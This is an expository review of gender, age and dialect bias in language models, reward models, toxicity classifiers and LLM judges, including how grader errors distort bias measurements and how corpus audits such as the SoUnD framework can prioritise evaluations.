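In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested ChatGPT as both a writer and a judge of résumés. In June 2024, they had its GPT-4o mini model write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience.

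The researchers then had the same model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men received the highest scores. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Each year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 0.8 points over 20 years. That difference is small on a 100-point scale, but it could affect rankings when many applicants have similar scores.

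In the scoring stage, the model scored résumés that it had already written differently for men and women, so this stage wasn't a matched-request test. An older man's résumé may have scored well because it described a better career. To isolate bias in the scoring, a tester would have to put different names on identical résumés.

Other tests have found little bias or a preference in the opposite direction. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by several families of models. It found no systematic difference in résumé length between men and women or between applicants with German and Turkish associations. It also found no broad gender difference in words for traits such as ambition or warmth, which recruiters often use differently for men and women. These measures can't detect differences in the jobs or qualifications that a résumé lists. In Wang and colleagues'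 2026 hiring tests, the instruction-tuned models favoured women.

The direction of gender bias in AI hiring tools depends on the model, the applicant's age and the task, and an average over all women can hide opposite effects on younger and older women. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that these tools disadvantage women.

### Where the skew comes from

Most evidence that the skew in deployed systems comes from pretraining data is indirect. Guilbeault and colleagues come closest to linking the two. They examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men in all the sources. In images from the film site IMDb, where they knew the celebrities' real ages, the gap was 6.5 years. They also measured associations in nine older language models trained on web text. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation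 between how male and how old a social role seemed was 0.87 across 3,495 roles.

US census data show no such age gap in the workforce, so ChatGPT probably didn't just learn the real ages of working men and women. Its résumés depart from the census in the same direction as the web does. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o mini's training data, and the researchers couldn't change that data to see whether the résumés changed. Later training could also have widened or narrowed the gap. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causes to future research.

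The skew in the children's stories seems to come at least partly from later training. Human writers already favour male animals, so pretraining could explain why the models favour male characters. It doesn't easily explain why 65% of GPT-5.1's characters were masculine but only 40% of GPT-4o's were, although the two models' pretraining data may also differ. In *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026), Walsh said that the team suspects companies of using neutral language to avoid gender bias, but that outsiders can't check this in proprietary models.

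Le Jeune and colleagues found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the 23 models, and they take this overlap as a sign of a common source. Companies train on much of the same web text, but they also use similar methods after pretraining, so the overlap can't show which is responsible. The researchers found no clear relationship between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations in that language.

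Hofmann and colleagues argue that the dialect prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of African American English, and that it survives because developers filter out, and train models against, only open racism. This explanation fits audits that found little African American English in web corpora and found that some of it was not written by ordinary speakers. Nobody has tested the explanation by retraining a model.

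The pronoun experiments on smaller models show that pretraining data can cause gender bias, but they don't show how much of a particular product's behaviour the data explains. Researchers could learn more by repeating the animal story test on Olmo 3's public base model and after each later stage of training, to see when the female characters disappear.

### Effects on people

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on how skewed content affects people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 459 participants from a nationally representative US sample to search Google Images for either occupations or unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for occupations uploaded an image of each one, then estimated the average age of people in that job.

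Participants who uploaded an image of a woman estimated ages 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded an image of a man for the same occupation. This gap overstates the effect of the images because participants chose which image to upload, and someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have picked a picture to match. Compared with the control group, participants who uploaded an image of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded an image of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

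A stricter comparison accounts for what people already believed. In the control group, participants who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated its average age as 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. Among those who had searched for occupations, the gap between female and male images was 0.84 years wider. This is reasonable evidence that online images can strengthen a stereotype, at least for a few minutes. The experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts longer, and it used a search engine, not a chatbot or image generator.

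The results on hiring are weaker. The more participants associated a job with men, the older they thought an ideal new employee should be (a correlation of 0.58 across occupations). But these ideal ages came from the control group, who hadn't seen images of the occupations, so they show a preference people already held and don't show that searching changed it.

There is even less evidence on AI output. The user studies that Smith and colleagues cite suggest that skewed generated images can change beliefs about the make-up of groups. Finkley and colleagues didn't test how their stories affect children and leave that to later work. In *StereoTales*, most raters agreed that certain associations reinforce harmful stereotypes, but they judged short pairs of attributes without reading the stories. Their ratings show what people consider harmful, which is some evidence of harm if a harmful output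 is already a harm, as Corvi and colleagues hold, but not enough if the harm lies in the output's effects on people, as Chien and Danks hold.

None of these dialect or résumé tests followed a real applicant or defendant, so they don't show whether biased outputs changed decisions and caused allocative harm. A biased score harms an applicant only if an employer acts on it. Human review may not prevent that, since people mirrored the hiring biases of AI systems in a study UW News reported on in 2025.

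## How bias enters the tools used to evaluate models

Large evaluations produce far more text than people can read, so most use an automated grader, such as a toxicity classifier, a reward model, or a general language model acting as a judge. Most of these graders began as models pretrained on web data. If that data gave the grader the same bias as the model it scores, the grader may not flag the biased replies that the evaluation was meant to find.

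Many benchmarks can also rely on the same few classifiers. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compared language models on six sets of prompts, the largest with 214,460, but scored all the replies with only three classifiers. An error in one classifier could therefore affect several benchmarks.

### How a grader's errors change the result

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies about each of two groups. If a share h of the replies is harmful, and the grader catches a share c of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harm is

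m = c·h + f·(1 − h).

The table works through two cases.

| Case | Group | True harmful rate | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | A | 5% | 90% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Hidden gap | B | 10% | 45% | 0% | 4.5% |
| False gap | A | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
| False gap | B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.3% |

In the first case, the model harms group B twice as often, but the grader finds 45 harmful replies in each group, so the measured gap disappears. The grader's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it labels about 97% of the 2,000 replies correctly. In the second case, the model treats both groups equally. The grader again finds 45 harmful replies in each group, but it also wrongly flags about 10 harmless replies for group A and 48 for group B.

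When harm is rare, false flags affect the measured rate of harm more than missed harm does. If 5% of replies are harmful, wrongly flagging an extra 1% of the harmless replies raises the measured rate by 0.95 percentage points, while catching an extra 1% of the harmful replies raises it by only 0.05.

Comparing two models on the same group is safer than comparing two groups. As long as c and f stay the same and c is larger than f, the more harmful model gets the higher measured rate. But both c and f depend on how the text is written, which varies between models.

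### Toxicity classifiers

Researchers have relied most on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter pretraining data. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still grades with Perspective, though it notes that other studies have found biases in the tool.

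How often Perspective is wrong depends heavily on the text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested it and four other commercial moderation services with about five million queries in 2024. These are Perspective's error rates on four datasets:

| Dataset | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long online comments) | 20.9% | 3.3% |
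| HateXplain (short posts, mostly explicit) | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| SBIC (implied stereotypes) | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly implicit) | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Part of the problem is the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. On ToxiGen, Perspective's area under the ROC curve was 83%, so a randomly chosen harmful text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. Many of the harmful texts it missed scored relatively high but still below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless texts.

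To test whether identity terms alone changed the scores, the researchers swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate scores most consistently, across all five services, while terms for Latino people often lowered them. In an extreme case, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

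A classifier could learn this from data like HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms used in the swaps were labeled hate speech. It could get most of these sentences right by treating the identity term itself as a sign of hate. It would then flag ordinary sentences about the group and miss insults that don't name it. The audit found both kinds of error, though the services may have changed since 2024.

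Dialect can have a similar effect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Xia and colleagues in which classifiers flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other text.

A grader can also change without notice. In a 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a common set of test prompts, with a later version of Perspective, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Rescoring a benchmark of 37 language models changed their ranking, although the models' outputs were the same. Such checks won't be possible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for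 5.9 million texts, which preserve past results but can't be used to grade new texts.

The review also criticises using the same tool to filter training data and to grade the model. Suppose a classifier wrongly treats everyday writing about gay people's lives as toxic. A developer who filters with it removes that writing, and the resulting model rarely produces anything like it. If the developer then grades the model with the same classifier, the model scores well partly because it has learned to leave gay people out.

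### Reward models

A reward model scores a reply to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of replies and use it mainly in preference training, so its biases can affect what another model learns as well as how testers rank that model.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They then converted the prompts and replies into African American English using rules for grammar and spelling. Every model picked the better reply less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the reply that gave a PIN higher in the dialect version.

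The reward models also scored the mainstream version of a reply above the dialect version, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. This result may depend on the conversion, because speakers of the dialect rated text produced by the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. But those pairs were mostly tweets without prompts, and reward models don't normally score text of that kind, so it isn't clear which result is closer to what happens with real users.

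A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found smaller and less consistent effects. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a problem written in either standard or African American English. Eight had a significant preference overall, but its direction changed with the task. On average, they favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. No task had an effect size above 0.25. Elle changed the dialect of the question, while Mire's team also changed that of the reply, so the two results are compatible. A reward model may give lower scores to replies in dialect but be little affected by dialect in the question.

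Some of a reward model's preferences come from the model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way.

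The researchers then trained reward models from both starting points on the same preference data. The gap narrowed with more data and had mostly closed by about 100,000 comparisons, but a model built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

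This is good evidence that the choice of starting model affects a grader, but weaker evidence that pretraining data does, because Llama and Gemma differ in more than their data. The study also measured broad values rather than stereotypes about groups. Still, its results mean a developer can't assume that careful preference data will remove whatever a reward model learned earlier.

### Language models as judges

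A language model can judge replies from written instructions, without special training. Testers often use one to decide whether a reply is biased, because bias is hard to define for a simpler classifier.

Ryu and colleagues tested how stable judges' verdicts are. Four judges assessed 3,822 replies to questions about two named people, such as which of two tired employees "lacked the stamina", and decided whether each reply pointed to one person, the other, or neither. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again.

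| Judge | Neutral verdict became a choice of person | Choice of person became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The typos changed 11% of the about 2,110 neutral verdicts Llama had given on clean replies, and 1.6% of GPT-5.4's. Ryu and colleagues conclude that noise makes fragile judges report bias where there is none. Random answers would also produce some imbalance, because two of the three possible answers name a person. If typos made some of a judge's answers random, those answers would move away from neutral a little more than twice as often as towards it. That could explain Gemma's result, but not Llama's or Qwen's.

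The study didn't check whether the judges' new choices matched a stereotype, so it is better evidence of unstable verdicts than of bias against particular groups. The typos were also artificial. In another test, the researchers used informal spelling and added particles such as "lah" and "yaar", from Singaporean and Indian English. Llama changed 12.0% of its verdicts, compared with 10.6% with social media fillers such as "lol". If one group's texts contain more nonstandard spelling, a judge that is sensitive to spelling could report more bias in them, as in the false gap above. Chatbots rarely make typos, so this problem matters most when a judge evaluates web pages or users' messages.

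Judges may also be biased themselves, and a tester who checks for this only by naming groups may miss it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) takes the results of Hofmann's team as a sign that preference training suppresses a model's reactions to explicit labels but leaves its reactions to dialect intact. But in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested was biased against dialect speakers, and more so when the prompt named the dialect than when it only used it. Testers therefore need to check a judge both with prompts that name the group or dialect and with prompts that use the dialect.

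### Image-text scores

For image generators, a common automatic grader is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture fits its prompt:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0).

CLIPScore inherits whatever associations CLIP has. Suppose CLIP's average similarity to the word "nurse" is 0.26 for pictures of women and 0.23 for pictures of men. CLIPScore, which multiplies that similarity by 2.5, would then give a typical picture of a female nurse 0.65 and a typical picture of a male nurse 0.58, although both fit the prompt. A developer who picked the generator with the highest average score would favour the one that draws more of its nurses as women.

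The comparison with LAION-400M found such associations in CLIP, and Hong's team found in its filtering test that CLIP's scores can favour some groups' captions over others'. But neither study tested how often this bias changes which generator scores best.

### What the test questions leave out

Even a perfect grader can only score replies to the prompts in the benchmark, which often come from the same sources as training data. In *ROBBIE*, the prompts for BOLD came from Wikipedia, those for RealToxicityPrompts from web text, and those for ToxiGen from GPT-3. A group that is rare in such text will also be rare in the tests.

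Esiobu and colleagues compared sets of prompts by how many of 12 demographic categories, such as age, disability and religion, each set covered. All the prompts were in English.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 77,272 | 0 |
| Regard | 60 | 3 |
| BOLD | 23,674 | 5 |
| AdvPromptSet | 199,403 | 5 |
| ToxiGen (version 2) | 431 | 6 |
| HolisticBiasR | 214,460 | 11 |

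The choice of benchmark can change how biased a model appears. The researchers counted a group as affected unless they had enough evidence that replies about it were no more negative than the benchmark's overall rate. By this measure, BLOOM, an open language model with 7.1 billion parameters, had 33% of groups affected on Regard and 75% on AdvPromptSet. A group with few prompts may count as affected simply for lack of evidence.

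Gaps in test data can also limit audits of the graders. In the 2025 audit of moderation services, word swaps supported no firm conclusion about disability because one of the two sets of sentences had no relevant examples and the other had very few. English-only tests miss stereotypes that appear mainly in other languages, as *StereoTales* found.

Rauh and colleagues found other gaps in 17 benchmarks. All but three tested for harm to the people a text describes, which leaves little coverage of harm to readers or to people whose dialect a system handles badly. Most of the texts were also short, and graders can misjudge a short text because it lacks context. For example, "They should all be killed" is alarming on its own, but not after a sentence about software experiments that contain a bug.

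Some test sentences don't measure what they claim to. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett and colleagues found that at most 58% of the tests in any of the four benchmarks they examined were free of flaws. The damage depends on how a model responds to the flawed tests. Suppose a benchmark consists of sentence pairs, 58% of them sound, and a model prefers the stereotype in 80% of the sound pairs. If its choices on the flawed pairs are no better than coin flips, its overall score will be

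0.58 × 80% + 0.42 × 50% ≈ 67%.

The model would look less biased than it is. If the more stereotypical sentence in the flawed pairs tended to have more common wording, the score could overstate its bias instead.

Hosseini and colleagues note that CrowS-Pairs, one of the four benchmarks, is no longer recommended by its own creators. The pronoun experiment on Pythia and the BabyLM experiments both used it. Their comparisons between matched training runs are more trustworthy than the individual scores, because a flawed sentence pair that produces the same result in both runs doesn't affect the difference between them. But the measured change may still be too large or too small.

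### When an audit uses a classifier

Corpus audits have the same weakness when they depend on a model to find people or dialects. Mire's team used the dialect classifier that made so many errors on C4 to estimate how much African American English appears in preference datasets and to check whether reward models score it lower. Corpus audits and reward model tests can therefore repeat the same errors.

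If an audit and an evaluation used the same tool, agreement between them is weak confirmation of their findings. The risk of error also depends on what the tool has to identify. For example, the automatic labels in LAION-400M were more reliable for gender than for race and ethnicity.

### Remedies and their limits

People can check a sample of the grader's decisions for each group, but the sample needs to include replies it passed as well as those it flagged. In the hidden-gap case, the grader passed 955 replies in each group, of which 5 were harmful in group A and 55 in group B. Someone who read 200 of the passed replies from each group would find about one harmful reply in A and 12 in B, enough to reveal the problem. Checking only the flagged replies would miss it, because all 45 in each group were harmful.

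Human readers have biases too. Ryu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to rate text as more toxic when it had features of African American English, and classifiers learn from such ratings. Choosing readers who know the dialect or belong to the group helps, but they may still disagree, as the native speakers who read the C4 sample did.

Researchers who publish a grader's error rates by group let others correct the measured rates. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

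h = (m − f)/(c − f).

For group B in the false-gap case, this is (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 5%, the true figure. But the correction needs accurate error rates. If a tester estimated the 5% rate of false flags from 200 harmless replies, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That alone would give the corrected rate an error of about 1.7 points, a third of its value. Measuring the share of harmful replies the grader catches takes even more reading. To estimate a 90% catch rate with a standard error of 3 points, the tester needs 100 harmful replies, which means reading about 2,000 replies if only 5% are harmful. The tester also has to measure the error rates on text similar to the replies being graded, because the rates can vary widely between datasets. Perspective missed 21% of harmful texts in one dataset and 75% in another.

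Using several graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two graders each miss 55% of the harm to a group and their errors are independent, both miss only 30%. If they miss the same replies, the second grader catches nothing more. Graders from different countries may still be too similar. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reports that ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers all showed elevated negative associations with African American English when the prompt was about a roommate, and nine did when it was about a neighbour. The paper attributes this to web-scale training data, though similar training after pretraining could also contribute. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma did differ in their broad values, so using both could balance some preferences. Counting a reply as harmful if either grader flags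 it also produces more false flags, because it includes those from both graders.

Some questions can be answered without a learned grader. To find out how often a model makes engineers male, a tester can count the pronouns in its stories about engineers, and an auditor can count them in the corpus the same way. Anyone can inspect the word list and repeat the count years later, but no one can repeat a classifier's measurement once the company has retired it. A count still misses whatever its word list leaves out. It is most useful for measuring which groups appear, and people still have to read a sample to find out how those groups are portrayed.

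## Using a corpus audit to decide which evaluations to run

Developers can't test a model for every bias against every group. Testing 50 groups on 20 topics in five languages would involve 5,000 combinations, and 200 replies for each would make a million replies to grade. Díaz and colleagues note that fairness evaluations tend to rely on a small number of popular datasets, which may not match the faults of a particular model. Developers can instead use a corpus audit to test first for the biases that the training data makes most likely.

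### The SoUnD framework

Díaz and colleagues designed the SoUnD framework partly for this purpose. It has three groups of analyses, one for each of its basic questions:

- Who is in the data? The auditor checks whether people appear at all, for example by detecting faces, and then looks for signs of social identity, such as pronouns, identity terms, dialect or apparent age.
- What is in the data? This covers topics, offensive speech, and sexual or violent images, as well as where the data came from, when it was published and in which languages. It also includes a check for overlap with benchmarks.
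- How are the two associated? The auditor combines the answers, for example by finding the topics that most often accompany each identity term.

Díaz and colleagues suggest starting with broad questions, such as how much of the data is sensitive, and then asking narrower ones, such as which groups appear alongside the sensitive content. They prioritize age, gender, and race or ethnicity, and don't expect anyone to run every combination.

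Each analysis has a short planning record. These three examples come from the longer list in the 2023 version by Díaz and colleagues:

| Field | Pronouns | Dialect | Identity terms and sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis object | The text itself | A classifier's labels | Text and a classifier's labels |
| Effort | Low | High | Low |
| Dependencies | List of pronouns | Dialect classifier | Image classifier |
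| Output | Count of each pronoun | Share of each dialect | How often each term appears with sexual images |
| Action | Flag the distribution | Flag, and consider rebalancing or stating the model's limits | Flag, and consider rebalancing if the model shows the same association |

The analysis object shows whether a result depends on a classifier, which may itself be biased. Dependencies can also go out of date. For example, Perspective, which the framework suggests for measuring offensive speech, is about to close.

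The effort ratings are for audits of English and Western data. Díaz and colleagues expect audits of other data to take more work, to build the tools and to decide which groups matter. If a developer runs only the low-effort analyses, the audit will mostly flag problems that researchers already have good tools for. Some analyses aren't possible yet, such as reliably finding hateful symbols in images.

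Once the auditor has a result, the available actions depend on the stage of development.

| Stage | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| Collecting and processing data | Add data to rebalance it, remove some, tag unwanted content, flag a result for later testing, or reject the dataset |
| Evaluating the model | Run additional benchmarks or create new ones |
| Writing documentation | Warn about limitations, or state when nobody should use the dataset |
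| Releasing the data or model | Set licence terms or restrict access |

Tagging marks unwanted content so that a model can learn to recognise it without freely producing it. Rejecting a dataset makes most sense when the developer is still choosing between several. After pretraining, changing the corpus has no effect on the model unless the developer retrains it, so further tests and warnings are usually cheaper. Even before pretraining, nobody can reliably predict how rebalancing the corpus will affect a large model. Benchmarks and fine-tuning datasets are smaller and easier to change than pretraining corpora, and a benchmark may justify more work because developers use it to judge many models.

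### From a finding to a test

Díaz and colleagues demonstrate the framework on C4 and LAION-400M. They recommend flagging certain results for evaluation but don't say which tests to run, so the last two columns of this table are suggestions.

| Finding | Suspected failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| C4 has about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones | The model makes people male when the prompt leaves gender open | Ask for stories about people of unstated gender and count the pronouns |
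| C4 uses old-age terms only 110,000 times, often with words such as "dementia" | The model portrays older people mainly as ill or frail | Request profiles that differ only in age and compare how often they mention illness |
| LAION-400M often pairs some queer identity terms with sexual images | An image generator makes sexual images from ordinary prompts | Generate everyday scenes with and without each identity term and count the sexual images |

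Female pronouns made up about 38% of those counted. This is a reason to suspect that the model will favor male characters in general, but it doesn't show which jobs or activities the model will treat as male. For that, the auditor has to count pronouns separately for each occupation. The topics differed less than the pronoun counts. Literature and history were among the top three for both "woman" and "man", and the other was entertainment for "woman" and religion for "man". Díaz and colleagues suggest duplicating text with the pronouns swapped, or resampling from sources with more equal topics. If resources are limited, they recommend documenting the imbalance and flagging it for evaluation.

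Old-age terms appear about once in every 3.2 million tokens of C4. "Elderly" tends to appear with "alzheimer" and "frail", and "ageing" with "wrinkles" and "collagen". Older people are ill more often than younger people, so a difference between the profiles doesn't by itself show bias. The tester needs a reference, such as the real rate of illness at each age, or can choose settings where health is irrelevant, such as a chess club. Filtering out text with words like "frail" would weaken the association between old age and illness but leave even less text about older people. Because that text is already scarce, the tester also needs to check separately how well the model answers questions about, say, starting a business at 70.

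Results for queer identity terms vary by word. The main topics for "lesbian" were adult videos and pornography, while those for "transgender" included social issues and discrimination. "Heterosexuality" also appeared mostly with pornography, probably because people seldom use the word in ordinary captions. A test should therefore cover each term separately and include prompts with no identity term, such as "a couple cooking dinner".

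A developer who filters out the sexual images needs to test for an additional risk. Díaz and colleagues estimate that filtering could remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms. The generator might then stop making sexual images of lesbian couples but also become worse at depicting lesbian couples in general. After filtering, the tester should therefore check whether the couple in the picture is recognisably two women, as well as whether the picture is sexual.

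### Ranking the tests

An audit of a large corpus can easily suggest more tests than a developer can afford. One way to rank them is

priority = skew × severity × exposure / cost,

where skew is the size of the imbalance in the data, severity is how bad the suspected failure would be, exposure is how often the planned product would meet the relevant situation, and cost is the cost of the test. The formula and the scores below are only an illustration, not part of SoUnD or an established method. They compare two imaginary products, an app that writes and illustrates children's stories and a text-only tool that summarises job applications. Each score runs from 1 to 3, with 0 for a situation that can't arise.

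| Suspected failure | Skew | Cost | Stories: severity, exposure | Stories: priority | Hiring: severity, exposure | Hiring: priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are male by default | 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | 12 | 1, 3 | 6 |
| Older people are ill or frail | 3 | 2 | 2, 2 | 6 | 3, 3 | 13.5 |
| Sexual images for queer identity terms | 3 | 2 | 3, 2 | 9 | 3, 0 | 0 |

The order of evaluations changes although the corpora are the same. Calling an applicant "he" by mistake is a fairly small error in a summary, but a hint of frailty could keep an older applicant from getting the job. For the story app, the preference for male characters comes first because it could affect almost every story and takes little effort to test.

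Small changes in the scores can also alter the order. If the pronoun test had a cost score of 2 instead of 1, its priority for the story app would fall from 12 to 6, and the image test would come first. The formula is therefore better for separating urgent tests from ones that can wait than for setting an exact order. It can also give a grave but rare failure the same score as a minor but common one, so a developer may reasonably test for the gravest failures whatever their score.

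Scoring the skew takes judgment too, because a 38% share of pronouns and an association with "dementia" aren't on the same scale. An auditor can avoid this problem by ranking only results that use the same measure, such as the share of women for each of several hundred occupations.

### How much an audit would catch

Ranking concepts by their skew in the data can help only if the most skewed ones also tend to be the most skewed in the model. In the comparison of LAION-400M with image models, the correlation between data skew and model skew was about 0.8 for gender. If the two are jointly normal (distributed as a two-dimensional bell curve), we can estimate from that correlation alone how many of the model's worst biases the audit would identify.

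Let x be a concept's skew in the data and y its skew in the model, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Then

y = 0.8x + 0.6z,

where z is a standard normal variable, independent of x, that stands for everything the audit doesn't predict. The factor 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²), which keeps the standard deviation of y at 1. A concept is in the top tenth on either measure if its value is above 1.28. Given x, the chance that y exceeds 1.28 is

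Φ((0.8x − 1.28)/0.6),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Concept's position in the data | x | Expected y | Chance of being in the model's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the top 10% | 1.28 | 1.03 | 33% |
| Just inside the top 5% | 1.64 | 1.32 | 52% |
| Just inside the top 1% | 2.33 | 1.86 | 83% |

Averaging this chance over all concepts in the top tenth of the data gives

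(1/0.1) ∫ φ(x) Φ((0.8x − 1.28)/0.6) dx ≈ 0.56,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs from 1.28 upwards. The most skewed tenth of concepts in the data therefore contains about 56% of the most skewed tenth in the model. With 200 concepts, a developer who tested the 20 most skewed in the data would find about 11 of the model's 20 worst. Choosing 20 at random would find about two.

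Testing more concepts catches more of them, and a weaker correlation catches fewer:

| Share of concepts tested | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | 79% | 51% | 20% |
| 30% | 90% | 65% | 30% |

If the correlation is 0.8, testing a fifth of the concepts instead of a tenth seems well worth the extra effort. The false alarms are also less wasteful than they sound, since about 79% of the concepts that rank in the top tenth in the data rank in the top fifth in the model.

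The 56% figure applies to skew in one direction, such as the concepts that lean most towards women. If the developer looks for the tenth of concepts furthest from the average in either direction, the figure drops to about 49%. The bell curve is also only an approximation, because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%, and many concepts may be close to one of those limits.

The correlation may be lower in other settings. It is unknown for race and ethnicity, and in OLMo it weakened after adaptation. The 0.5 column may therefore be closer to what a developer should expect for a finished chatbot, though nobody has established a typical figure.

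A developer can check how well the audit works by also testing some concepts that it didn't flag. Suppose the audit flags a tenth of all concepts. If the correlation is 0.8, about 5% of the others should be in the model's top tenth, so a random sample of 200 unflagged concepts should contain about 10 of them. If the audit were useless, the sample would contain about 20. A result near 20 would be a good reason to stop relying on the ranking for that model.

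### Objections to starting from the data

Díaz and colleagues decline to link any particular distribution in the data to a fixed risk. They argue that researchers know too little about when a skew becomes harmful, and that acceptable differences change with time, place and use. A ranking is still useful for deciding what to test first, because it depends only on larger skews making failures more likely, not on whether a 38% female share is harmful or safe. For most groups other than men and women, even that weaker assumption lacks evidence, so the ranking is closer to an informed guess. Díaz and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as the overwhelmingly sexual content associated with the label "Asian" in some data, which they consider bad enough to justify changing the data before anyone tests a model.

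Groups that an auditor can't count are a more serious problem. The C4 demonstration has no figure for nonbinary pronouns because Díaz and colleagues could not reliably separate singular "they" from plural "they". Religion and disability often aren't visible in a photograph. Surnames can also mislead, since Hispanic surnames are common in both Latin America and the Philippines. If the ranking treats a missing count as a skew of zero, these groups go to the bottom, although some may be among the worst represented.

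*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, describes the same difficulty. An audit may print the same clean result because there is no disparity, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small for it to detect anything. An auditor should therefore record "not measured" separately from "no skew found", and the developer should test some of the unmeasured groups anyway. Díaz and colleagues similarly recommend considering nonbinary people in later evaluations despite having no count of them.

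Hooker criticizes data fixes because they require knowing what to look for. Audits have the same problem, and auditors' own biases affect what they choose to count. As an alternative, Díaz and colleagues describe Hooker's use of model compression to find the examples on which a model is most likely to lose accuracy. Someone can then check those examples for a pattern that nobody had thought to count. This method needs a trained model, so it complements a data audit but can't replace one done before training.

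A corpus audit also can't detect biases that arise in post-training, such as sycophancy. Díaz and colleagues suggest applying the framework to fine-tuning data and model-generated data too, which would cover some of these biases. The developer should still run the same tests on the base model and the finished one, and report the raw scores for both, because adjusted scores can mislead. In one case in *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a study of language models as fact-checkers, the raw bias grew after post-training, but a measure that the researchers had rescaled to allow for the model's better judgment suggested that the bias was gone.

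Another approach is to start from the intended use and turn to the corpus later. A company that sells a hiring tool has to test whether the tool treats men and women equally, even if an audit showed no gender skew in the training data. For a product with one clear purpose, this seems the better starting point, and the audit can then help to choose among the remaining tests. The audit is more useful for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list everything people will do with it.

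The two approaches overlap in practice. Exposure and severity in the ranking formula both depend on the intended use. Díaz and colleagues also expect most auditors to start with aims that come from company policy, known benchmarks or research on a particular risk, and they advise looking at groups that similar systems have harmed before.

### Choosing the form of the test

Even when an audit identifies the right group to test, the result can depend on the form of the test. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten frontier models, first for gender and occupation and then for age and social class. Eight of the tests detected bias. The other two, well-known benchmarks that ask about bias directly, no longer revealed much because the models had learned to answer neutrally.

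The direction of the bias also differed between tests. When models had to choose between two people, they mostly favoured the group that stereotypes put at a disadvantage. In hiring decisions, they chose the working-class candidate 273 times out of 278. But when they wrote freely or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, they followed stereotypes.

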